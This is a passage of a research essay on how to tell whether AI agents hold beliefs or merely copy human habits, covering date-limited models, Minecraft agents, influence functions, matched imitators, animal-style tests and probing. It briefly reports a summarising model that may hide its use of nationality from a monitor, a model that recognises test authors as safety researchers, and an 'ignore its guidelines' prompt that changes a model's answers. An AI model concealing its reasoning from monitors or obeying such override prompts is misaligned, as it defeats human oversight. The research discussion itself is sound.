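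The agent might still apply habits from other areas of life. People take their furniture out before someone demolishes their house, and an agent might treat a folder in the same way. But it would then have to treat the spreadsheet as something inside "archive" that deletion would destroy, which is a large part of what we wanted to find out. Copying explains less of an agent's behavior as the examples available to it become less similar to its task.

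### Models trained only on old text

A simpler way to withhold a whole area of life from a model is to train it only on text from before that area existed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Nobody had used a digital computer by then, so the model can't have learned from this text how people look for files on one. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several similar models, including the Ranke-4B family, with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946.

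Levine and colleagues gave their older-text models a few short Python programs and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on web pages. Their correct programs were all either single lines or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by shifting every letter five places forward, and the task was to write a function that decoded it. The model reused the function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

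Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understood inverse functions. One changed character is weak evidence, particularly when a model has many attempts. But this model had not read thousands of programs that encode and decode messages, so the change is stronger evidence than it would be from a model trained on the web.

Ricdomolm, a developer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, turned the 1930 model into a coding agent by training it further on 100,000 trajectories of agents working on software. According to *talkie-1930-coder*, this enabled the model to solve an average of 20 out of 446 software problems, or 4.48%. A web-trained model of the same design solved 5.75% after the same further training. The difference is fewer than six problems, while the 1930 model's results ranged from 16 to 23 problems over five runs.

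So the recordings probably taught these agents most of the little they could do, and reading about computers beforehand helped only slightly. Later training can also easily undo a control on pretraining. The 1930 model had no computer users to copy until its developer gave it 100,000 recordings of agents using computers. To preserve the control, developers could instead give such a model a manual and reward it for completing tasks, though a model this weak might never succeed often enough to learn.

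Modern information can also get into the training data by accident, because old books may have modern introductions and some documents carry the wrong date. An earlier version of the 1930 model contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, and the current one contains information about the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues also used present-day Claude models in training, to judge the model's answers and to hold practice conversations with it. They say that this kind of training inevitably affects how the model behaves. After it, the earlier version started to write in lists like those on modern websites.

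Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to prevent this by restricting the example answers in later training to words found in historical documents. They also collected 2,344 events to test their model's knowledge and whether its cut-off date holds. One common check measures the probability a model assigns to a description of an event, which should be lower for later events. But some descriptions are harder for any model to predict, so *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a date-limited model of classical Chinese, recommends comparing the results with a control model's.

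Even a perfect cut-off would remove only some of the relevant examples. In a Victorian novel, for example, a clerk who can't find a letter in one drawer looks in another. An agent could have learned from such stories to keep looking when something is missing, although it would still have to work out which commands amount to looking.

### Finding diamonds with and without human play

Developers can avoid leaks by using no human examples. Two systems that learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft show the difference this makes. To get a diamond, a player has to cut wood to make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a stone pickaxe, use that to mine iron ore, smelt the ore to make an iron pickaxe, and use that to mine the diamond deep underground.

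OpenAI's VPT, which Bowen Baker and colleagues described in 2022, learned to play Minecraft from people. The team paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They used these recordings to train a model to infer the player's actions at each moment from the video before and after it. With this model they labeled about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet, and then trained an agent to imitate the labeled actions.

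The agent learned to cut down trees, make basic tools and pillar jump, which means climbing by repeatedly jumping and placing a block underfoot. The team then trained it further on videos of the early part of the game, and afterward rewarded it for obtaining the items needed to make a diamond pickaxe. With this training, it found diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute games and made the pickaxe in 2.5%. An agent that received the same rewards but had not learned from people never learned even to collect wood reliably.

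DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learned without any human play. Its network started with random settings. In each game, it received a reward the first time it obtained each of 12 items, from a log to a diamond. It learned a world model from its own experience and improved its choices by practicing on the model's predictions. Every agent the researchers trained found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, although the agents found diamonds in only a small share of games.

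VPT found diamonds more often, but DreamerV3's behavior is better evidence that an agent has beliefs about the game. Suppose an agent selects its iron pickaxe when it reaches a diamond, even though it also has a stone one. In a person, this would suggest a belief that the stone pickaxe won't work. VPT had learned from many videos of people choosing the right tool, so we would expect it to do the same whether or not it had the belief. DreamerV3 had nobody to copy, so the choice has to come from its own experience of what each tool does.

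DreamerV3's selection of the iron pickaxe might still be a habit, because its rewards for diamonds could have strengthened a link between seeing a diamond and selecting that tool. Some other actions, such as making the pickaxe, are even weaker evidence of beliefs. The pickaxe was one of the 12 rewarded items, so an agent might make one without representing what it is for. The researchers chose these items because they knew how to get a diamond, so some human knowledge reached the agent through its rewards.

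The success rates of the two systems are not directly comparable. VPT used the mouse and keyboard as a person would, even to move items in the game's menus. DreamerV3 chose from a short list of actions, could craft an item with a single action, and broke blocks faster than players normally can. It is good evidence that an agent can learn to carry out a long series of steps without copying anyone. More importantly, though, it never learned any language, so we can't ask it to add October's figures to a spreadsheet. R1-Zero could understand that request, but only because it had first learned from human text.

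### Tracing an action to its examples

If developers can't remove the relevant examples, they may be able to find out which ones produced a given action. Attribution methods try to do this, most simply by searching the training data for similar text. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool that takes an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models and finds passages in the training data that match parts of it word for word.

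But an example can affect a model without sharing any words with its output. Influence functions estimate how much more probable an output $q$ would become if a training example $z$ had counted slightly more during training:

$$\text{influence}(z, q) \approx \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, and $\nabla L(z)$ describes how the loss on $z$ changes as each of the network's settings changes. The influence is positive if adjusting the settings to help the network predict $z$ would also help it produce $q$. The matrix $H$ describes how the slope of the training loss changes as the settings change. It is far too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

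In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential passages were more often related to the output by theme than by wording. In 2024 Laura Ruis and colleagues compared factual questions with simple mathematical problems. The most influential documents often contained the answers to the factual questions, but almost never the answers to the mathematical problems. A document that influenced the answer to one mathematical problem tended to influence the answers to others of the same type, and many of these documents demonstrated a method for solving them.

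A similar analysis could help interpret an agent's response to the request to delete "archive". If the agent rescues the spreadsheet and the most influential examples show people rescuing files, it probably copied the routine. If the examples are mostly explanations of what deletion does, it is more likely to have worked out what to do. However, attribution identifies the examples an agent learned from without showing whether they taught it a fixed routine or how to keep track of what is in a folder.

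Attribution also requires access to the training data, which the leading developers don't publish. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traces chatbots' statements about their own minds to the training data of two families of small models with open data, Pythia and OLMo 2. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of Pythia's pretraining data. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close substitute for OLMo 2's pretraining data, but about 2,664 times per billion in the example conversations that OLMo 2's developers trained it on after pretraining.

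After pretraining, OLMo 2 gave the word "feelings" a 0.1% probability of coming next after "As an AI language model, I don't have". After training on the example conversations, the probability was 25%. Šekrst had expected the model to learn the phrase's usual endings in pretraining. The finished model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a direct question, but when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines, it said it was conscious in 19 of 25. Šekrst concludes that neither answer is evidence about what is going on inside the model.

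An inner state may contribute to a sentence even if we can trace the sentence to its source in the training data. As Šekrst notes, people also learn how to talk about feelings, but we have independent evidence that what they say depends on what they feel. It is easier to study whether an agent's actions depend on an inner state, since we can at least move a file and see whether the agent goes somewhere else.

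A fixed phrase is also unusually easy to trace. Šekrst compared changes in the frequency of other kinds of sentences with changes in the probability the model assigned them, and the two didn't rise and fall together, although there were only seven cases. Searching for something and then using the result has no fixed wording. Researchers could look for this behavior in collections of recorded computer use such as AgentNet, where each step is a labeled action, but agents trained on these recordings usually start from models whose pretraining data are secret.

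### Building a matched imitator

All of these methods try to find out whether copying explains an agent's behavior. Another approach is to measure how well a system can do on the same tests by copying, without belief. This requires a matched imitator, which is a comparison system trained on the same actions as the agent but built to lack the state we are testing for. Its pass rate on a test estimates the marker's false-positive rate, which is how often an agent without the belief would pass. We need that rate to calculate the likelihood ratio, and would otherwise have to guess it.

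Suppose we want to know whether an agent believes that the spreadsheet is in "archive". We train the agent and an imitator on the same recordings, but let the imitator see only the current screen and the latest request. We check that the imitator does as well as the agent on tasks that don't require memory. Then we have both find the spreadsheet. We clear the screen, ask them to delete "archive", and count how often each avoids deleting the spreadsheet.

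When we make the request, the imitator has no information about where the spreadsheet is. It might still pass, for example by backing up every folder before deleting it. If it first lists the folder's contents, it will see the spreadsheet and might form the belief then, so we would have to exclude those trials or hide the file names.

Suppose agents with the belief would pass 80% of the time. If the imitator passes in 60 out of 100 trials, the likelihood ratio is about $0.8/0.6 \approx 1.3$, so passing is weak evidence of the belief. If the imitator passes in only 3, the ratio is about 27. With only 100 trials, its true pass rate could be as high as 8.5%, but the ratio would still be about 9, which is good evidence. Even if we don't know how often agents with the belief pass, the ratio can't be more than $1/f$, where $f$ is the false-positive rate.

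The estimate is only as good as our reasons for thinking that the imitator lacks the belief and resembles the copiers we are worried about. We can be sure that an imitator with no memory lacks the belief, because we have removed the information it would need. But a skeptic worries that the agent remembers the search results and uses them out of habit. If the agent passes and this imitator fails, we know that the test requires memory, but not that it requires belief.

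We could instead write a script that opens whatever path a search prints and deletes whatever folder the user names. The script has the same information as the agent, and we know it has no belief because we wrote it. But it is a poor match because it has only the habits we thought of, while an agent may have learned thousands from the recordings it was trained on.

A closer match would be a set of separate networks, each trained on recordings of one type of request, such as finding files or deleting folders. Each could see the whole session, but no state inside one could affect what another did. This design would rule out a single belief that guides many kinds of action. But the network for deletions might still have learned to keep track of files by itself, and the better it copied people, the harder this would be to rule out.

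Nobody appears to have published a study of belief in language-model agents that uses a matched imitator. The two coding agents that started from the 1930 model and its web-trained counterpart are a different kind of matched pair. They differ in their pretraining data, but we don't know whether either has beliefs. The closest precedent may be the pigeons that Epstein and his colleagues trained to pass a version of the mirror test.

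Like those pigeons, one imitator can show that a test is too easy, but if it fails, another might still pass. Researchers would do better to build several imitators that lack the belief for different reasons and use the highest pass rate among them as the baseline. Each of these imitators must fail in some situation if dispositionalists are right, but if representationalists are right, one might never fail, and researchers would have to look inside it to find out whether it had the belief.

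## Designing tests in which copying and belief predict different actions

If a matched imitator passes a test as often as the agent does, researchers need a situation in which an agent with the belief would act differently from one with only a copied habit.

### The dog at the door

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a dog that whines at the door, is let out by its owner, and goes off to play in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden, or it may whine because it expects the owner to think it needs the toilet. Both explanations predict the whining, so observing more of it wouldn't help us decide between them. Smith and colleagues suggest seeing what the dog does when its owner is clearly skeptical. If it just keeps whining, it probably has only the learned habit.

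A test can distinguish a belief from a habit only if the two lead to different actions. If a believer would make some choice 90% of the time and an agent with the habit would make it 10% of the time, seeing that choice once gives a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of belief, and seeing it in two independent trials gives 81. These ratios apply only to that habit, since a different habit could produce the choice at a different rate.

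It can be hard to tell which explanation is right even when we know how a model was trained. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarize loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It might do this to hide its use of nationality from the monitor, or it might have a reflex to criticize certain applicants. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow, but they say we would need to investigate further. We could, for example, tell the model that the monitor is off. A model that was hiding its use of nationality could then mention it, while a model with only the reflex would probably write the same summaries.

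### Two rooms and two instructions

Suppose an agent controls a robot in a building with two rooms, A and B. The agent sees someone put a box in one of the rooms and close both doors. We then tell it either to fetch the box or to enter a room while avoiding the box. This gives four cases:

| Where the box is | Instruction | Room a believer enters | Room the robot enters if the agent goes wherever it last saw the box |
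|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fetch | A | A |
| A | Avoid | B | A |
| B | Fetch | B | B |
| B | Avoid | A | B |

The believer's choice reverses if we change either the location or the instruction. An agent that always goes where the box was last seen responds only to the location, so it chooses correctly in two of the four cases. It would get a perfect score if we tested only fetching.

An agent that always enters room A would also be right in two of the four cases. Any fixed rule that ignores either the location or the instruction gets exactly two cases right, because changing the ignored factor changes the right answer but not the rule's answer. An agent that guesses would get all four cases right about 6% of the time, and would do so in five rounds out of five about once in a million attempts.

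The instruction must not name the room, and the agent must get no feedback before it chooses. The tester should also choose the box's location at random. If the agent made the first choice itself, it might treat its own guess as evidence of where the box was, as a copier can when it has to guess which box holds a key.

The same design works for the moved file. The spreadsheet is in "archive" or "reports", and the user asks the agent either to open the folder that holds it or to delete the other folder.

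However, an agent could pass all four cases with two habits, one for fetching and one for avoiding. To make this explanation less likely, we can vary how the agent finds out where the box is. It might see someone put the box in a room, read a message saying where it is, or learn that the other room is empty. We can also vary the task by asking the agent to fetch the box, avoid it, lock it in, direct a visitor to it, or say where it is.

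With three sources of information and five tasks, an agent that has a separate habit for each combination needs 15 habits. An agent with a single state that represents the location needs only eight links, three to set the state and five to use it. If the agent has practiced some combinations and succeeds at others it has never encountered, the single state is the better explanation. The agent would also meet Starzak and Newen's standard for belief, since it would combine its information about the box with different goals. A representationalist could then look for the state inside the agent.

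### When the usual human move is wrong

We can make copying less useful by changing a rule that people normally rely on. Suppose the robot opens doors by pressing buttons, and someone has rewired them so that button A opens room B. The right button now depends on the location, the instruction and the wiring. Any fixed rule that ignores one of these factors gets exactly four of the eight possible cases right. Most people press the button labeled with the room they want, so an agent that has only copied them will press the wrong one. It would be best to let the agent discover the wiring by trying the buttons, because telling it in a notice which button to press would give away the answer.

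In a well-known riddle, a father and son are in a car crash, and the father dies. At the hospital, the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that language models still gave this answer when the riddle said that the mother had died, or stressed that the surgeon was a man. We would expect this if the models had copied the familiar answer.

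Another test gave a more mixed result. *Position*, a 2025 paper on using methods from animal research to test language models, describes an experiment with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The prompt ranked seven animals by size, comparing each one with the next, and the model had to pick the bigger of two animals. It was right 97% of the time when the ranking matched the animals' real sizes. When the researchers reversed the ranking, so that the prompt described small animals as bigger than large ones, its answers followed from the prompt 78% of the time. When they replaced the animals with meaningless strings of letters, it scored 92%.

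What GPT-4o had learned about real animals evidently interfered with its answers. But it still scored 78% on the reversed ranking, where a model that only repeated what people say about animals' sizes would have scored close to 0%. GPT-4o was mostly using the facts in the prompt, even when they contradicted nearly everything people had written on the subject.

### Devaluing a result for an agent

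Outcome devaluation showed that a rat's lever pressing can depend on whether it still wants the food. A version for an agent could have four steps:

1. Use rewards to train the agent in a game with two commands that have invented names, "dax" and "fep". Dax produces blue tokens and fep produces red ones. Each token earns a point, and the agent practices until it uses both commands about equally.
2. Remove the commands. Tell the agent that tokens of one color now cost a point each, without mentioning the commands. Devalue blue for half of the copies of the agent and red for the other half.
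3. Offer the agent free tokens of both colors. If it still takes the devalued color, the devaluation has failed, and the next step can't tell us whether it was acting on a belief.
4. Bring back the commands but hide what they produce. Count how often the agent uses each one.

Suppose we have devalued blue tokens. An agent that wants points and represents dax as producing blue tokens should stop using dax immediately. An agent with only a rewarded habit should use dax as often as before, since it has never been penalized for using it. There are no recordings of people using dax or fep, so the agent can't have copied a routine for them. The second command shows whether the agent has changed its choice or just become less active.

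Even if the agent has learned from human text to avoid whatever produces something bad, as a skeptic could say, it can apply this lesson to dax only if it has the information that dax produces blue tokens. Having that information is most of the belief we are testing for.

It matters that the agent learned during training what the commands do. If it instead learned this earlier in the same session, a line such as "dax: 1 blue token" might still be in its prompt. It would have to combine that line with the news about blue tokens, so passing would still be some evidence of belief. But we would learn little about whether long training produces habits. To study that, researchers could compare agents that have earned 100 rewards with agents that have earned 10,000. If only the first group passed, the longer training would have had the same effect on agents as on Adams's rats.

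### Finding out what the agent wants

Suppose the box is in room A and the robot enters room B. The robot may believe the box is in A and want to avoid it, or believe the box is in B and want to fetch it. With only two rooms, reversing both the belief and the goal leaves the robot's action unchanged.

Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets us predict the third. In most situations, "feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating" are reasonable guesses about what an animal wants, so researchers can infer what it believes from what it does. It is much less clear what drives, if any, a language model has, so we may have to infer both its beliefs and its goals from the same actions. Knowing how developers trained the model doesn't solve this problem. Smith and colleagues compare saying that a model's goal is to reduce its training loss to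 saying that an animal's goal is to maximize its genetic fitness, which isn't something animals think about.

In the test with two rooms, we can check the agent's goals by starting with the doors open. If the agent goes to the box when we say "fetch" and into the other room when we say "avoid", the instructions work as intended. We then close the doors and change nothing else. If the agent now makes mistakes, it probably has the right goal but has lost track of the box.

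Putting a goal in the prompt doesn't ensure that a model will pursue only that goal. In the game of points and pain, for example, some models gave up points although the prompt told them to get as many as possible. Models may have other goals from their training, such as avoiding upsetting topics.

A model may also treat a test as fiction. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from MASK, a test of honesty. In the scenario, Gemini guarded a secret facility and had to tell the president whether there had been a breach. Its reply described its own posture and expression, as in a story. Smith and colleagues also asked what job the author of such prompts probably had, and Gemini often answered AI safety researcher. If Gemini says something false in this scenario, it may be writing a character's dialogue and not trying to deceive anyone.

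In another experiment, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. They found it very hard to get Gemini to drop this claim, and they think the prompt really changed what it believed about itself. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. Small changes in wording may therefore affect whether a model believes something or merely plays along, which is a problem for any test that compares its behavior under different instructions.

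Tests in which agents act can avoid some of this uncertainty. Smith and colleagues point out that speaking and acting are not clearly distinct for a model in a conversation, whereas an agent that runs commands can do something that contradicts what it says. They also warn that behavior in realistic tasks has more possible explanations. A simple choice between two rooms avoids many of these, although the agent might still treat it as a game.

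### Testing language models with methods from animal research

*Position* recommends designing controls as if you were trying to refute your own explanation. It describes a 1967 study in which chimpanzees saw a picture and then had to choose the matching one from several options. The chimpanzees were right more than 90% of the time, but further controls showed that they had learned 17 separate rules for what to choose rather than matching the pictures.

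*Position* also recommends varying the materials, studying how a subject fails, and keeping claims about behavior separate from claims about what produces it. The task should also suit the subject, because an animal may fail if it can't perceive the materials or has no reason to take part.

The researchers gave GPT-4o a version of a task that psychologists use with animals. They put seven unrelated words, here called A to G, in a secret order. In each trial the model chose between two neighbors, such as B and C, and was told whether it was right. The earlier word was always correct. After 60 trials, they tested it on new pairs, such as B and F. Both of these words had been correct against the word after them and wrong against the word before them, so a habit of choosing whichever word had been correct more often would not favor either.

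GPT-4o learned the neighboring pairs within three to five trials but chose correctly in only 40% of the new pairs, about chance. It had apparently learned which word to choose in each pair without learning the order. Newer models might do better, but passing the test wouldn't prove that a model had worked out the order. Psychologists can also explain this kind of inference in animals with theories based only on association and reward.

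*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turns nine standard experiments on rats and mice into text games. In each, the model sees a map made of keyboard characters and can move forward, turn left or right, or stay still. The prompt gives maximizing reward as the only goal, without explaining how to do it. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials on average, compared with 68.0% for the best model with downloadable weights and 38.0% for random moves. Bugaud estimated from published studies that trained rodents would succeed about 78.9% of the time, although no rodent has done these versions of the tasks.

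Some of the games are poor tests of belief. A simple program that learns by trial and error which action works in each situation succeeded in 98% of trials of a lever-pressing game and 100% of trials of a shock-avoidance game, so passing these two requires little more than habit. Another game is based on a maze in which rodents have to remember where a hidden platform is, but its text map marks the platform with a symbol, so a model doesn't need to remember it.

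Another maze is more useful because the player has to collect food from four of its eight arms without revisiting an arm. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time in the view of the maze where it performed best, whereas the best model with downloadable weights succeeded in 10% of trials. To succeed, Claude had to keep track of where it had been, using either the recent moves in its prompt or the short notes the game lets it write.

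None of the nine games changes the value of a reward after the model has learned how to get it. Adding a devaluation step to the lever-pressing task could help distinguish a belief about the lever from a habit of pressing it.

### Games that don't explain the rules

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests whether agents can learn how an unfamiliar game works. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and a list of permitted actions. It isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions it needs with the number needed by people new to the game. A score of 100% means that the agent completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

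The best verified score for a leading model rose from 0.51% at the launch to 7.78% in July. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% in a setup that also preserved its earlier reasoning. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

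Faisal (2026) reports the December results in *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%, with its earlier reasoning preserved. In the standard setup it scored 70.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, at 81.2%. In a separate competition for open-source systems that can run offline, the winner scored 72.56%.

The agents' methods are at least as relevant to belief as their scores. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra described the games as sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of what was happening. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that uses short series of actions to test its hypotheses about a game, and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the hypotheses it has ruled out. Zeng and colleagues had models write a game's rules as a program, check the program against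 what had happened so far, and use it to plan.

A rule in one of these files can be true or false. The agent revises it when the evidence changes, and the rule affects what the agent does next. Such a rule comes much closer to meeting Fodor's conditions for belief than a path that an agent copies from a search result.

The score measures only how efficiently an agent wins. To test whether it can use the same information for another purpose, we could wait until it has learned a game, then ask it to lose as quickly as possible or to win without touching a certain color. This would be like telling the robot to avoid the box it had always fetched. An agent that had learned how the game works could make a new plan, while one that had learned only which moves tend to win would have to start again.

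### What a failure shows

Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who does well on their tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor would reasonably start to doubt that the student understands arithmetic. Critics of language models use similar reasoning when a model solves a problem but fails on a slightly different version. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such failures can be evidence against an ability, but only if nothing else explains them equally well.

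These tests rely on a distinction between competence, what a system can do, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Language models used to have trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model receives this word as a few chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so its mistake may come from the way the word is split rather than from an inability to count. If so, it should do better when we put spaces between the letters.

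Early results on ARC-AGI-3 underestimated what models could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6, with the same weights, scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In Bugaud's games, one model's success rate ranged from 20% to 57% depending on factors such as how much history it saw and how many moves it made at a time, although these comparisons used only 15 trials per game.

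However, the distinction between competence and performance is less helpful for beliefs than for abilities, because an agent has a belief at a particular time. Someone who forgets that a file is in "archive" no longer believes it is there, even if they are excellent at learning where files are. Similarly, an agent that loses its earlier reasoning halfway through a game may no longer have the beliefs it had formed about the rules. Its failure would then be good evidence of what it believes at that point, but not of what the same model could believe with a better memory.

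People also make mistakes that don't show they lack a belief. When researchers ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know that Noah built the ark. Early and smaller language models made the same mistake. Grzankowski and colleagues think that the wrong answers to the surgeon riddle may have a similar cause, because a familiar question quickly prompts a familiar answer. To check this, we could ask the model who died in the crash before asking who the surgeon is. If it says that the mother died and then says that the surgeon is the mother, it is harder to argue that it just overlooked her death.

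Without checks like this, we could explain away any failure. In Bugaud's avoidance task, for example, most of the leading models succeeded in only 10% to 40% of trials, while an older model with downloadable weights succeeded in 95%. Bugaud suggests that the leading models may be too cautious about acting while the rewards are still hard to interpret. We could test this by giving them more time. If they still didn't move when the warning signal came on, we would have more reason to think they hadn't learned what it meant.

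Some failures are evidence against belief only under certain theories. People tend to feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts what they believe, and on one very detailed account this discomfort could be part of what belief is. An agent that calmly dropped a refuted hypothesis would not meet that standard, but an interpretationist might see it as an ideal believer. Researchers therefore need to say before the experiment which account of belief they are testing.

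### What a success shows

An agent may pass a test by repeating what it learned from similar examples in its training data. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss tests of whether a model understands that someone else has a false belief. Changing the characters' names in such a test makes the question new only in a trivial sense. They point out that nobody has established how different a task must be to count as new, and that developers rarely publish the training data we would need to compare it with.

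Even a very unusual task may recombine familiar ones. But human creativity also depends heavily on reusing what people have seen before, so we can't require every part of a task to be new. We learn more by asking which part of the agent's success its training could explain. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent could have learned how to investigate a game from human text, but it must have learned the rules of an unpublished game by playing it.

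Publishing a test makes it less useful for testing later models. If researchers published the test with two rooms, developers might train models on articles that explain what a believer would do in each of the four cases. ARC Prize keeps some of its games hidden so that nobody can memorize the solutions. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on a hidden set. The public games may have been more familiar to the model, or they may be easier.

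Hidden games don't prevent developers from practicing on similar ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a top competition score of 24% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the series. Faisal reports that the top score was 91.25% a year later, and the foundation now plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

Practice may produce a real ability, though. *Position* describes an experiment in which pigeons learned to choose matching pictures. Pigeons that trained with 24 pictures memorized what to do with each one, but those that trained with much larger sets of up to 768 learned the general rule. An agent that has practiced thousands of varied tests of belief might similarly have learned to keep track of where things are, because memorizing all the answers would be harder.

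To find out whether an agent has memorized the answers to a published test, researchers could write a program that generates new versions with different objects, layouts and rules, and use each version only once. If an agent does much better on the published versions than on the new ones, it has probably memorized some of the answers. They would also need to check that the new versions aren't harder, which they could do by giving both sets to a model trained before the test was published.

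## Looking for the belief inside the agent

An agent that passes newly generated tests may still have learned habits that happen to work on them, and each further test rules out only some of those habits. Birch has a similar worry about tests for sentience, so turns to evidence about how a system works inside. A chatbot can't fake its own architecture, because training on text about feelings or brains doesn't change the structure its developers gave its network.

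Examining an agent's architecture helps less with a belief about where a spreadsheet is, because the architecture is the same wherever the spreadsheet is. Reading the search results changes the agent's activations, and how they change depends on its training. Developers don't normally reward an agent for activations that impress researchers, so its activations are less likely than its words to have been shaped to persuade. But an agent can inherit inner states from the people it copies, just as it can inherit habits.

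### Four conditions for a belief-like state

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling a representation inside a language model belief-like. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. The paper mainly concerns how models represent the truth of sentences, but we can apply its conditions to the moved spreadsheet.

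- **Accuracy:** what researchers read from the representation should mostly be right where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. In our example, it should usually match the folder that holds the spreadsheet.
- **Coherence:** the agent shouldn't represent the spreadsheet as being only in "archive" and also as being in "reports", and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result.
- **Uniformity:** the same kind of representation should work across subjects, for invoices and photographs as well as spreadsheets. Herrmann and Levinstein want this largely for practical reasons, because researchers can't do much with a representation they have to find again for each subject.
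- **Use:** the model should use the representation as a belief when it works out what to do or write.

A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that it has found a belief. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true sentences from false ones very well, but their sentences contained no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", and on a set of common facts the accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that coincided with truth in the original sentences. Other properties, such as being something that most Westerners believe, are harder to separate from truth.

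This is also why accuracy does little to answer the gaming problem. A model trained on human text can benefit from representing which statements people accept, and on settled questions people mostly accept the true ones. Coherence and uniformity are more helpful, because we would not expect unrelated habits to fit together. Use is the most relevant condition, since it concerns whether the state affects the agent's actions as a belief would. But a state could meet all four conditions and still represent somebody else's belief.

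### Reading a state and changing it

A probe takes only a model's activations as input, not the prompt. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares probing to decoding brain scans, except that researchers can record every artificial neuron exactly. It describes a probe that distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using activations from the twelfth layer of a small Llama model. The information was harder to read from later layers. A model can therefore give a wrong answer even though its earlier activations distinguished the right one.

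So finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. After a search prints the spreadsheet's path, a probe could probably recover the word "archive" from the activations of any agent that has read the path, even one that only reuses paths.

To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers intervene by changing its activations while leaving the prompt alone. For grammar, the effect is fairly easy to predict. If they change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" as the next word instead of "are". The effect of changing a belief is harder to predict because it also depends on the agent's goal.

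An intervention can also change what the agent does without changing what it believes. Suppose we edit the agent's activations and it opens "reports" instead of "archive". We may have changed its representation of where the spreadsheet is, or only made it more likely to write the word "reports". To find out, we could make the same edit and ask it to delete the folder that doesn't hold the spreadsheet. It should delete "archive" if we changed its belief, but it will tend to delete "reports" if we only made that word more likely.

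*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) checked language models against all four conditions. The study probed the running record that each layer of the network reads and adds to, and individual attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Large models distinguished true statements from false ones well, and pushing activations in the direction the probes had found reliably changed what the models did. Probes trained on varied subjects found a direction that worked across them. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results support attributing beliefs to models on some standard accounts, especially undemanding functionalist ones.

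*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models' representations rarely obeyed the rules of probability exactly. People's beliefs don't either, so this isn't a strong objection. A bigger limitation is that evidence about whether a model represents general statements as true doesn't show whether an agent has a similar state about a file it has just found.

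### Paris or New York

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) studied states that form while a model works on a question. In one example, the prompt says that the capital of France is New York and then asks for the capital. The model reasons before giving a final answer.

To see which answer was dominant inside the model, the researchers took activations from its reasoning and inserted them into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then mentioned Paris, for example, they counted Paris as present in those activations. Their score is the share of activations that contained the true answer by this test minus the share that contained the false one.

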